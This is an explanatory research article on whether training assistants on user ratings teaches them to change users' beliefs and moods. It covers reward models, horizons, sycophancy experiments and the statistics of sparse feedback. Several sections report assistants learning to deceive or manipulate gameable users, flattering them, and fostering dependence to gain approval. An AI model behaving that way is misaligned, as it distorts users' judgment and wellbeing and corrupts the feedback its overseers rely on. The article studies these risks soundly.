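# Whether training on user feedback teaches AI assistants to influence their users

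## How user feedback trains an assistant, and the case for doubting that it teaches influence

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are language models, programs that write text a fragment at a time, and their developers train them further on judgments of their answers. Some of these judgments come from users, who can give a message a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. Training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. But a rating depends on the user as well as the answer, so an assistant could get better ratings either by answering better or by changing what its users believe, feel or want so that they become easier to please. *User influence* means such a change in beliefs, mood or preferences, caused by what the assistant says during the interaction. It is easy to show in theory that user influence could raise ratings, but whether ordinary training teaches it is harder to establish and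 remains in dispute.

### The training loop

A developer starts with a base model, which has learned from a huge body of text to predict the next fragment, and trains it to imitate good answers until it responds to questions the way an assistant should. The next stage is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of a GPT-4o update it withdrew for flattering users, describes this stage as giving the model a prompt, having it write responses, rating them, and changing the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

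The model under training is the *policy*, a probability distribution over responses $y$ given the conversation so far, $x$. Suppose a user asks how to answer a rude email, and the policy produces four responses that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.5. For each response, a typical algorithm pushes the model's internal weights in the direction

$$\big(r(x,y)-\bar r\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x),$$

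where $r(x,y)$ is the score, $\bar r$ the average score and $\pi(y\mid x)$ the probability that the policy gives to the response. The response that scored 0.8 becomes more probable, the one that scored 0.2 less so, and the two in the middle shift a third as hard. Nothing else about the response enters the formula. If one reply earned its 0.8 by solving the user's problem, and another by persuading the user that there was no problem, both get the same push.

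Developers also limit how far the pushing can go. The textbook version of the objective, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives it, is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The last term is the *KL penalty*. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model it started from, in units called nats. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty for each nat.

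### Where the score comes from

In the recipe OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, the score comes indirectly from paid raters, who follow written instructions to compare responses to the same prompt. The developer uses their choices to train a *reward model*, usually a second language model, to predict how people will rate a response. The reward model then scores the policy's outputs, so no human is needed during the reinforcement learning itself. According to Lambert, InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

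Unlike raters, users follow no instructions, and most of them never rate anything. When they do press a button, they mark one response, whereas a rater would have compared two. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the hearts that people can attach to messages from Meta's chatbot. About 0.1% of messages get one. The Meta team trained a reward model on a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough of them to learn from. The model takes up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt and the response, and predicts the probability that the response will get a heart. It can therefore score any response, including those that nobody marked.

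A developer can also train the policy directly on user ratings, without a reward model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from simulated users. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a good or bad label on each response. In each round, they collected conversations with the current policy and trained it on the labels, then used the new policy in the next round. A policy trained directly on ratings learns only from the conversations that someone rated.

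It also matters how much of the conversation a score covers. In the standard set-up, each response is scored separately. Lambert points out that the prompts come from a stored dataset and that the model's response does not determine the next prompt, whereas most reinforcement learning problems span many steps because each action affects later ones. If a reply at turn two puts the user in a generous mood and they press thumbs-up at turn five, the reply at turn two gets no credit. Its *horizon*, the number of future turns that count towards its reward, is zero.

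A *conversation-level reward* is a single score for a whole conversation, and it credits every response, including the early ones. Whether the user returns the next day could serve as one, though Han and colleagues warn that such very long-term signals can be much harder to model than hearts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an intermediate approach. The policy talks with a simulated user, the reward model scores each reply given the conversation so far, and the mean of those scores becomes the reward for the run.

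### A judge whom the conversation has changed

A paid rater compares two answers to a stranger's question without having taken part in the conversation. A user may have spent half an hour in it, and any effect it had on their beliefs and mood is still present when they rate the answer.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write $\theta$ for a person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a single reward function, but their model has one for each $\theta$, so the same exchange can score well in one state and badly in another. The assistant's actions can also move the person between states. Choosing when to ask for a rating therefore means choosing which state's reward function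 to use. They liken standard training on human feedback to scoring everything by the person's final state, since people judge a response after it has affected them.

On that reading, raters differ from users only in degree. A rater also reads the response before judging it, and an authoritative tone may sway them. Some raters also hold the conversation themselves. In an early interface from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, a worker chatted with the model and chose between two replies. One open question Lambert lists, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, is whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers, given the risk that they reward agreement. Splitting the two jobs is awkward because a live conversation can't wait for someone else to rate the replies, and it is impossible with real users.

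*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises a related worry that paid raters' mental state while working may affect their choices. The size of the effect on model behaviour is unknown, but the argument about detection also applies to users. A developer normally checks a reward model against ratings held back from its training, and if those ratings come from the same affected people, the model will pass. A reward model trained on feedback from users whom an assistant had already influenced would pass for the same reason.

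### Tailoring and influence

A woman planning to open a café writes to an assistant, "I think the location is the best thing about my plan. Do you agree?" The assistant answers, "Yes, the location is a real strength," and she presses thumbs-up. This is *tailoring*, because the response fits what she already believed and need not have changed anything about her. If the location is poor, the response is also *sycophancy*, which is tailoring that sacrifices accuracy or sound judgment to endorse or flatter the user.

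Now suppose she writes, "I'm not sure about the location. Should I get figures on passing trade?" and the assistant answers, "Every good founder has these nerves. The people who wait for figures never open." She relaxes and stops wanting figures. Two messages later she gives a thumbs-up to a cheerful paragraph about names for the café, which she would have found irrelevant at the start of the conversation. This is user influence, because the assistant's reply changed her mood and her idea of a useful answer, and that change led to the thumbs-up.

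One reply can do both, since hearing agreement may harden a belief. To separate them one has to ask what would have happened otherwise, and this is how Carroll and colleagues define influence. A policy $\pi$ influences a person if

$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid \pi)\neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid \pi_{\mathrm{noop}}),$$

that is, if the person's cognitive states over $H$ steps develop differently from how they would have developed under $\pi_{\mathrm{noop}}$, a policy of doing nothing. By this test a good explanation is influence too, and so is successful therapy. Nobody is objecting to those. The worry concerns influence that training selects because it brings in ratings, whether or not it does the user any good.

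Showing that an assistant influences its users takes different evidence from showing that it tailors its answers to them. An assistant that agrees with everybody may well have learned tailoring from its rewards. To show that it influences users, a researcher has to measure its effect on them. To show that training taught it to do so, the researcher also has to compare it with the model before training.

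### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

"The assistant has an incentive to influence its users" can mean several things, which *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives separate names. An incentive is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise the reward. It is *revealed* to a learning algorithm if the algorithm would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training experience, and *hidden* if not. It is *pursued* if the trained model engages in the behaviour.

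A system that recommends news might be rewarded for predicting clicks. Some readers are easier to predict than others, so the system has an incentive to drive away the difficult ones. That incentive stays hidden if the algorithm doesn't register how its recommendations affect who comes back. Experiments with small learners showed that changing the training procedure can reveal the incentive, even when the performance measure stays the same. The system still may not drive anyone away, because working out which articles repel which readers may be too hard, or there may be easier ways to gain accuracy.

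The assistant has an incentive to soothe the café owner if soothing her raises the ratings she gives later. Training that scores each response separately, over stored conversations, doesn't credit the soothing reply for a higher rating two messages later, but training that rewards the whole conversation does. If the soothing reply itself gets a thumbs-up, even response-by-response training credits it for that immediate rating.

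Most of the dispute is about the second and third steps. A sceptic can accept that more pliable users give better ratings and still deny that any realistic training run would teach an assistant to act on this. The definition of "revealed" allows as much experience as the algorithm needs, so noise that more data would average out does not stop an incentive from counting as revealed. That noise may well still stop an assistant from learning to pursue the incentive in a finite training run.

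### The case for doubt, and the reply

Similar scepticism appeared earlier in the debate over recommender systems. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, went through articles warning that these systems addict people or mainly expose them to opinions like their own, and found the arguments unconvincing. In Shah's experience, people who have studied the subject in depth see different problems. The doubts about assistants come down to four claims, each identifying a step at which influence on users could fail to become learned behaviour.

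1. Influence barely moves ratings. People press thumbs-up because an answer was useful, and a few paragraphs from a chatbot leave most of them much as they were. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, take manipulation seriously as a threat, yet they accept the principle behind this claim: a system that hardly affects people will probably have no incentive to change them, because the change is impossible or not worth the trouble.

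2. Ratings are too rare and too noisy. *Reward density* is the share of responses or conversations that receive any feedback, and at Meta's figure for hearts a million messages yield about a thousand. Each heart reflects the usefulness of the answer, its tone, the topic and the sort of day the user is having. *Credit assignment*, working out which of many actions caused a reward that came later, then has to pick one soothing sentence out of all that. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, describe feedback in chat logs as a good way to understand users but a noisy signal to learn from.

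3. Training does not move the model far enough. The KL penalty charges for every departure from the starting model, so a style of talking that is foreign to that model has to earn a lot of reward before it is worth the price. User feedback is also seldom the only reward. Even in their most aggressive run, Han and colleagues gave hearts a weight of 0.3, against 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

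4. The model seldom tries the behaviour. Reinforcement learning strengthens what the policy happens to produce, and a response that never occurs never gets a score. Williams and colleagues grant the point about their own experiments: they started from a safety-trained model whose only means of exploring was random sampling, so nothing guaranteed that it would come across harmful ways of winning approval.

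Those who expect training to teach influence have an answer to each of these doubts. They argue that people's judgments shift with what they have just seen. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which a single video about the system under evaluation significantly changed the preferences that labellers gave. Although ratings are rare, a reward model can learn from them to score every response, and training on one raised the rate of hearts in Meta's live test by up to 28%. The policy also may not have to move far, because a slight change of emphasis can be enough to alter what a user decides.

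Williams and colleagues found that random sampling was enough for their policies to try the behaviour. The policies learned to deceive and manipulate simulated users within a few rounds of training. This happened even when only 2% of the users were *gameable*, meaning that harmful or misleading replies could lead them to give positive feedback. They expect better exploration to make such behaviour more effective.

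## When changing the user raises the reward

An assistant has an incentive to influence users only if influence raises the reward. Carroll and colleagues use small invented examples to show that it can, depending on how many steps count and when the person gives the score. The evidence on how much influence raises the reward with real people comes from experiments on agreement and a large study of rated conversations, and it covers tailoring far better than influence.

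### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues illustrate their state-dependent reward functions, $R_\theta$, with a user called Bob, who is in either his natural state or an influenced one. At each step, the assistant either shows him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state, or does nothing, which returns him to the natural one. In his natural state, Bob assigns a reward of −100 to being shown conspiracy theories and 10 to being left alone. In the influenced state, he assigns them 100 and −100, respectively.

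Suppose Bob scores each step from the state he is in when the step begins, and training maximizes the total over $H$ steps:

$$U_{\mathrm{RT}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

Here $a_t$ is the action and $s_t$ is the outside situation, which never changes in this example. Carroll and colleagues call this total the real-time reward. At the first step Bob has not yet changed, so showing him conspiracy theories gives a reward of $-100$. The theories also change him, so showing them gives a reward of $100$ at every later step, for as long as the assistant continues.

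| Steps counted | Total for doing nothing | Total for influencing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

In the first step, influencing the user earns 110 less reward than doing nothing. Each later step earns 90 more, so influence earns a higher total reward from the third step onward.

The same calculation applies to the café owner who wanted figures on passing trade. Suppose that soothing her makes a thumbs-up for that reply 5 percentage points less likely, and a thumbs-up for each later reply 1 point more likely. The assistant then needs six later replies before soothing her earns it more thumbs-ups overall. If the gain is only a tenth of a point per reply, it needs more than fifty, and few conversations last that long. A sceptic can accept everything about Bob and still say that the effect on real users is this small.

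An incentive to influence a user doesn't make the influence bad. Carroll and colleagues give a second example, in which an AI fitness trainer nudges a tired woman called Diana to exercise. She resents the first nudge but is glad of the nudges once she has some energy. Many people would welcome that influence, though her case is mathematically identical to Bob's.

### When the person gives the score

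Now suppose Bob waits until the end and scores every step from his final state. Influencing him then earns a higher reward even when there is only one step. Conspiracy theories turn him into someone who rates them 100, while doing nothing leaves him as someone who rates doing nothing 10.

The café owner is in the same position if the soothing reply has already calmed her by the time she rates it, so training that scores each response separately can still reward a reply for influencing the user.

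A developer could try to remove the incentive by scoring everything using the preferences Bob has in his initial state, as a reward model would if it learned them before training and then stayed fixed. This protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collects the ratings, the policy that earns the most reward keeps him one, and makes him one again if he changes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They add that retraining the reward model periodically may not help, because Bob will ask for more of the same.

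Judging outcomes only by a person's original preferences can even favour changing that person. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but will hate the life once he has it. An assistant that serves his original ambition helps him become a poet and keeps encouraging him after he becomes unhappy.

### Three effects of the horizon

Researchers had disagreed about whether short horizons prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two views by separating three effects. Their horizon includes the current step, so a horizon of one is the standard set-up for assistants, in which training ignores future turns.

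- **Which influence is possible.** If it takes five steps to win someone over, a system that trains on episodes of three steps never gets to do it.
- **Whether influence repays its cost.** Changing someone takes time that the system could have spent earning ordinary reward. With Bob, one or two steps are too few to make up for this.
- **Whether long-run harm shows up in the reward.** Some influence pays at first and costs more later. A short horizon leaves out the later cost, so here it is the longer horizon that removes the incentive.

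All three appear in one of their numerical examples. Doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. The person takes one step to change, so no influence can be rewarded within a horizon of one step. With horizons of two to five steps, influence is possible but earns less in total than doing nothing. With horizons of six to fifteen, it earns more: 10 against 6 over six steps, for example. From sixteen steps on it earns less again, starting with 15 against 16. A developer who tested only horizons of five and twenty steps would therefore miss the incentive to influence the person.

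### A theorem for long horizons

Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for settings with two states of mind, natural ($\theta_N$) and influenced ($\theta_I$). The person starts in $\theta_N$, every action has a certain outcome, and one particular action moves the person to $\theta_I$ for good. Let $\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns in the long run, starting from situation $s$ and state $\theta$:

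$$\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)=\lim_{h\to\infty}\frac{1}{h}\,U_{\mathrm{RT}}(\xi_{0:h}\mid \pi,\,s_0=s,\,\theta_0=\theta),$$

where $\xi_{0:h}$ is the course of events over the first $h$ steps. Write $s'$ for the situation just after the influencing action and $\Pi_N$ for the policies that never influence the person. The theorem requires some policy $\pi$ for which

$$\bar r(\pi,s',\theta_I)-\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_N}\bar r(\pi',s_0,\theta_N)>\epsilon,$$

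with $\epsilon$ a positive margin. If there is one, then for every sufficiently long horizon, all the policies that maximize real-time reward influence the person.

If an influenced person gives better ratings on average, influence is optimal over a long enough horizon, however much reward is lost at the start. This loss is a fixed amount $K$, while the benefit grows by roughly $\epsilon$ with every step, so influence yields more reward overall once the horizon $H$ is greater than about $K/\epsilon$.

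For assistants, much depends on the size of that ratio and on the assumption that the change is permanent. Bob's change isn't permanent, since he recovers when the assistant stops, and influencing him raises the reward only because the assistant can renew the influence without losing any reward. A new belief may outlast a conversation, but a good mood may fade within an hour. If the reward covers only one conversation, nothing after it counts, and the conversation may end well before $K/\epsilon$ turns have passed.

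### Clickbait, and harm that never reaches the reward

Keeping horizons as short as possible, a strategy the theorem could suggest, does not guarantee that a system will avoid harmful influence. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a recommender can offer ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more at once, but it leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, and after that they give lower rewards. With a horizon of one step, the recommender always shows clickbait to a user who still trusts it. With a longer horizon, the best policy shows news until the last step and then clickbait, because the disillusionment can no longer reduce the total reward.

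YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. Carroll and colleagues warn that a recommender with a longer horizon might also learn to make its users addicted, which a recommender with a horizon of one step could not do.

A longer horizon helps only if the harm eventually lowers the reward. In *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, Adorno, Moharir and Kandala simulate a lonely user for whom repeated short-term comfort builds up hidden harm. The agents they trained on engagement gave immediate relief but left the loneliness unchanged. Something similar may happen when an assistant talks a user into sending an angry letter. If the user regrets the letter a week later but never returns to complain, no rating records the regret, however many turns the developer includes in the reward.

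### What agreement does to people and to their ratings

The examples prove that the incentive can exist, but someone made up the numbers. With real users, the natural comparison is between an agreeable reply $y'$ and a candid one $y$. Let $\theta'$ be the user's state after the agreeable reply and $\theta$ their state after the candid one. The difference in ratings splits into two parts:

$$R_{\theta'}(y')-R_{\theta}(y)=\underbrace{R_{\theta}(y')-R_{\theta}(y)}_{\text{tailoring}}+\underbrace{R_{\theta'}(y')-R_{\theta}(y')}_{\text{influence}}.$$

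The first part of the increase in reward is how much more a person whose state hasn't changed likes the agreeable reply. The second is how much the change in the person adds. To measure the second part, a researcher would have to put people in different states and have them rate the same reply.

In a 2023 paper described in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. This early evidence shows that agreeing with people was rewarded overall, but not that the agreement changed anybody.

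*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized experiments about personal conflicts, which measured how sycophancy affected people as well as ratings. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict in which a Reddit community had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took the narrator's side or agreed with the community, and answered questions as if they were the narrator. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with an AI model that the researchers had modified to be either sycophantic or not.

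The table gives the difference that the sycophantic model made on seven-point scales, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Hypothetical conflict | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Rated quality of the responses | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |

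The first two rows measure influence, and they are evidence that a chatbot can noticeably change people. One conversation about a real quarrel made a full point's difference to how strongly people believed they were in the right. Controlling for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI hardly altered the effects. A later version in *Science*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) under the same title, reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, in which a single interaction again made people less willing to take responsibility.

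Both groups heard from an AI, so part of the gap may come from the candid model persuading people that they had been wrong. Carroll and colleagues' definition requires a comparison with doing nothing, which would take a group that got no advice.

The evidence on ratings supports the sceptic more. In the live chat, people rated the sycophantic model's quality less than half a point higher than the other model's, a difference of 9% of the other model's average. The experiment doesn't show how much of that difference came from tailoring and how much from influence. People may have liked being told they were right, and might have liked it just as much if their opinion of themselves hadn't changed. The video experiment in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* comes closer to isolating the effect of influence, though in that experiment a video changed people's beliefs, rather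 than the AI system.

Influence is more likely to raise reward by increasing trust. In both experiments, people trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A user who trusts the assistant more may rate its later answers higher, and a developer who rewards return visits would be rewarding that trust directly. Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions right after the interaction, so we still don't know how much trust would raise later ratings or return visits.

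### Ratings of real conversations

The best evidence from actual users is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They looked for conversations with *disempowerment potential*, meaning conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. In typical cases, the assistant confirms a user's persecution story, declares a partner "toxic", or writes every message in a courtship. A Claude model graded each conversation's disempowerment potential from none to severe. On a test set, over 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's.

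The comparison of ratings covered 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which a user had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. For each of the three kinds of distortion, the share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so it isn't merely a result of people rating coding help more harshly than relationship advice.

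Most of this evidence is again about tailoring, because the assistant most often risked distorting a user's picture of reality by validating what the user already believed. The study also doesn't show how the same user would have rated a more careful reply, and people who come for validation may give high ratings anyway.

Sharma and colleagues get closer to measuring influence when they look at conversations where the distortion seems to have actually happened. The share of thumbs-up was again above average in conversations where users had apparently adopted a false belief. It was well below average where users had acted on the assistant's advice or adopted its value judgments, and the distortion showed in what they wrote. This fits the clickbait example, in which influence raises the reward until the person notices the harm, and then lowers it.

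The comparison is partly circular, though, because the study sorted conversations in part by how pleased the users sounded and then found that the pleased users gave better ratings. Remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" counted as signs of an adopted belief, but they also express approval. The signs of a distorted action included regret, and someone who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up.

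Influencing users can also raise the overall thumbs-up rate only slightly. The average is 79.8%, so no group of conversations can exceed it by more than about 20 points. At the peak in August 2025, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief in roughly 1% of rated conversations. Even if all of those had earned a thumbs-up, the overall rate would have risen by about 0.2 points. Moderate or severe potential appeared in fewer than 10% of rated conversations, so it could add at most 2 points.

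Even if influencing users raises the reward only slightly on average, a policy can learn to do it just in the conversations where the gain is larger. Training that compares several replies to the same prompt responds to the gain on that prompt, however rare such prompts are. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from December 2025, about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. If influencing users raises the reward anywhere, it is probably in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

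Sharma and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on which users choose to rate replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited a disempowering answer, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and used a reward model to choose among them. In one case, a tired user asked the assistant to "just decide for me". The reward model scored a reply that issued orders at 0.838 and one that offered much the same advice but left the choice to the user at −0.139.

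Over the whole set, however, choosing the highest-scoring replies did not much change the share of disempowering ones. The developers had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may offset any advantage disempowering replies have in raw thumbs-up data, but the model did not reliably penalize those replies.

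## How much a single rating can teach: noise, rarity and credit assignment

Even if influencing users raises the reward a little, training still has to detect that gain in ratings that few users give and that depend mostly on other things. This was the sceptic's second claim, and much of it can be checked with arithmetic.

### One score for a whole conversation

Take a conversation with $T$ replies that receives a single score $R$ at the end. Write $y_t$ for the assistant's reply at turn $t$ and $x_t$ for everything that came before it. The probability of the whole conversation is the policy's probabilities for its replies multiplied by the user's probabilities for theirs. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the user's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the model's weights. What remains is the policy gradient, the update that this conversation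 contributes to training:

$$g=(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x_t).$$

Here $b$ is a baseline, usually the average score. The factor $(R-b)$ multiplies the whole sum, so every reply gets the same credit. If the café owner's conversation has six replies and ends with a thumbs-up, the reply that soothed her, the one that suggested names for the café and the one that fixed a typo all get the same multiplier.

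Only repetition can separate the replies that affected the score from those that didn't. For any given $x_t$, the terms $\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x_t)$ average to zero over the replies the policy might have given. So if the choice of reply at some turn doesn't affect the score, the pushes it receives in different conversations cancel out. A reply that makes a good score more likely gets more pushes up than down, and the difference accumulates.

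The other pushes are noise until they cancel, and longer conversations have more of this noise. If the terms for different replies are roughly independent, their variances add, so the variance of $g$ grows in proportion to $T$. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) derive the same rule for the fragments of text within one response, ignoring any correlation between them. When they had a 7-billion-parameter model answer one maths question 128 times, the variance grew in proportion to the length of the answer.

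The *signal-to-noise ratio* is the size of the average update in some direction, divided by its random variation. If only one of $T$ replies affects the score, the average update stays the same as $T$ grows, while the random variation grows with $\sqrt T$. Averaging over $N$ conversations improves the ratio by a factor of $\sqrt N$, so training needs up to $T$ times as many conversations to compensate. For example, it could need twenty times as many conversations when each has twenty replies as when each is a single exchange. The true factor may be smaller, because noise from the typing error only matters to the extent that it changes the same weights as the soothing.

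### At most one bit

A rating with two possible values carries at most one bit of information, as much as the toss of a fair coin. If 80% of ratings are positive, each carries 0.72 bits on average. *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single final rating supplies a fixed amount of information however long the conversation was, whereas rating every part of the conversation supplies an amount that grows with its length.

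In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text, and it learns from every fragment. With a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments, each one can provide up to about 17 bits of information. The essay *bits per sample*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where a model may write tens of thousands of fragments before it receives one score.

This argument implies that reinforcement learning on language models should be extremely inefficient, yet it keeps succeeding. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from this puzzle. One bit per score limits how much a training run can teach in total, but some behaviours may take very few bits to learn.

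### Two bounds on the signal

When most responses earn nothing, a stricter limit applies. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, consider a reward that is zero except when some event $S$ occurs, which happens with probability $\varepsilon_0$. Let $Z$ be the amount by which one response moves the model in a chosen direction. Since $Z$ is zero outside $S$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

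$$\big|\mathbb{E}[Z]\big|\le\sqrt{\varepsilon_0}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Z^2]},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{SNR}=\frac{|\mathbb{E}[Z]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Z^2]}}\le\sqrt{\varepsilon_0}.$$

Finding out even whether the model should move forwards or backwards in that direction then takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon_0$ responses.

Let $S$ be the event that a user rates the conversation. If users rate 1% of conversations, the ratio is at most 0.1 and training needs at least about a hundred conversations. At 0.1%, the share of messages that get a heart at Meta, it needs at least about a thousand. These numbers are small, but they are for the best case, in which every rated conversation pushes the model the same way. Training would need far more conversations to teach a tactic that changes only one rating in fifty.

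The bound assumes that each task is a single response, that all responses come from the initial model, and that the update uses the raw reward with no baseline subtracted. The last assumption matters less if the developer discards unrated conversations, because they then contribute nothing to the update with or without a baseline, and the same inequality holds.

Very common success also leaves little to learn from, because if nearly everyone presses thumbs-up, nearly every score equals the average. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, derive a bound that shrinks to zero as the success rate approaches 0% or 100%, though they have since added a notice that the preprint contains an issue they are investigating. An approval rate of 80% is far enough from either extreme that this is not the main obstacle.

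The second bound concerns tasks in which several steps must all succeed. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, suppose that a task has $n$ steps, that each succeeds with probability $p$, and that the model earns a reward only if all of them do. The average update is then proportional to $np^{\,n-1}$ and its standard deviation to $np^{\,(n-2)/2}$, which gives

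$$\mathrm{SNR}=\Theta\big(p^{\,n/2}\big).$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "proportional to, for large $n$". The amount of data needed grows as $1/p^n$. With $p=0.5$, ten steps multiply it by about a thousand and twenty steps by about a million. This agrees with the first bound, because the chance that all $n$ steps succeed is $p^n$, and its square root is $p^{n/2}$. The proof assumes that the steps succeed independently and with the same probability, and that the model attempts one step per turn.

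Experiments on synthetic maths problems show how fast learning deteriorates as the number of steps grows. Training on the final answer alone raised a small model's success rate from 13% to 68% on 8-step problems, but only from 6% to 8% on 16-step problems. When Fu and colleagues gave credit for intermediate results, separately for each part of the solution, success on the 16-step problems reached 42%. That method needs a worked solution to compare against. Nobody would write one for influencing a user, so influence that takes many steps would have to be rewarded in some other way.

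### Thirty-one million conversations

A worked example puts the sceptic's case in concrete terms. Suppose that a soothing tactic raises the share of positive ratings from 80% to 82%, that the assistant uses it in 1% of conversations, and that users rate 1% of conversations. Someone who wants to detect the effect might accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for an 80% chance of catching a real effect. The number of rated conversations that must show the tactic is about

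$$n\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{\delta^2}=7.84\times\frac{0.8\times0.2}{0.02^2}\approx 3{,}100,$$

where $p$ is the usual share of positive ratings and $\delta$ is the lift. The two numbers in brackets come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The formula treats the usual share as known, which is reasonable because 99% of the rated conversations don't show the tactic and can be used to estimate it.

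Only one conversation in 10,000 both shows the tactic and has a rating, so collecting 3,100 such conversations takes about 31 million in total. The table shows how this total changes under different assumptions, varied first one at a time.

| Change to the example | Rated conversations that must show the tactic | Conversations in all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,100 | 31 million |
| Lift of 1 point | 12,500 | 125 million |
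| Lift of 5 points | 500 | 5 million |
| Usual share of positive ratings 50% | 4,900 | 49 million |
| Tactic in 10% of conversations | 3,100 | 3.1 million |
| Tactic in 0.1% of conversations | 3,100 | 310 million |
| Users rate 10% of conversations | 3,100 | 3.1 million |
| Users rate 0.1% of conversations | 3,100 | 310 million |
| Lift of 5 points, tactic in 10%, users rate 10% | 500 | 50,000 |
| Lift of 1 point, tactic in 0.1%, users rate 0.1% | 12,500 | 12.5 billion |

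The size of the lift matters most, because halving it quadruples the data needed, while making either the tactic or the ratings half as common only doubles the data needed. The requirement ranges from fifty thousand conversations to more than twelve billion, and nobody has measured the lift from influence on real users well enough to say where a real tactic would fall.

The sceptic is right about small services. The two public chat logs that Liu and colleagues studied, LMSYS and WildChat, each hold about a million conversations. Under the example's assumptions, a service of that size would have only about a hundred rated conversations showing the tactic, too few to reliably detect a lift smaller than about 11 points.

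A large service can collect enough conversations to detect small effects. The study of Claude's ratings by Sharma, McCain and colleagues covered 563,612 rated conversations. If 1% of those showed the tactic, there would be about 5,600, enough to detect a lift of 1.5 points. A service with 100 million conversations a day would pass 31 million in under eight hours and reach the 12.5 billion in the last row in about four months.

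The calculation is for an analyst who already knows which tactic to look for, whereas training has no list of tactics and so picks up noise in every direction the model can move. But training can change the model without a statistically significant result. A run on a tenth of the 31 million conversations still gets, on average, a tenth of the push towards the tactic, along with a good deal of noise.

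### Does the noise cancel?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether errors in the reward only slow learning or can also change its outcome. They model a grader that sometimes rewards wrong answers and sometimes fails to reward right ones. Let $J$ be the probability that a right answer earns a reward minus the probability that a wrong one does. Right answers eventually take over if $J$ is positive, however noisy the grader is, and wrong answers take over if $J$ is negative. They saw the same reversal when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code and deliberately corrupted its test results.

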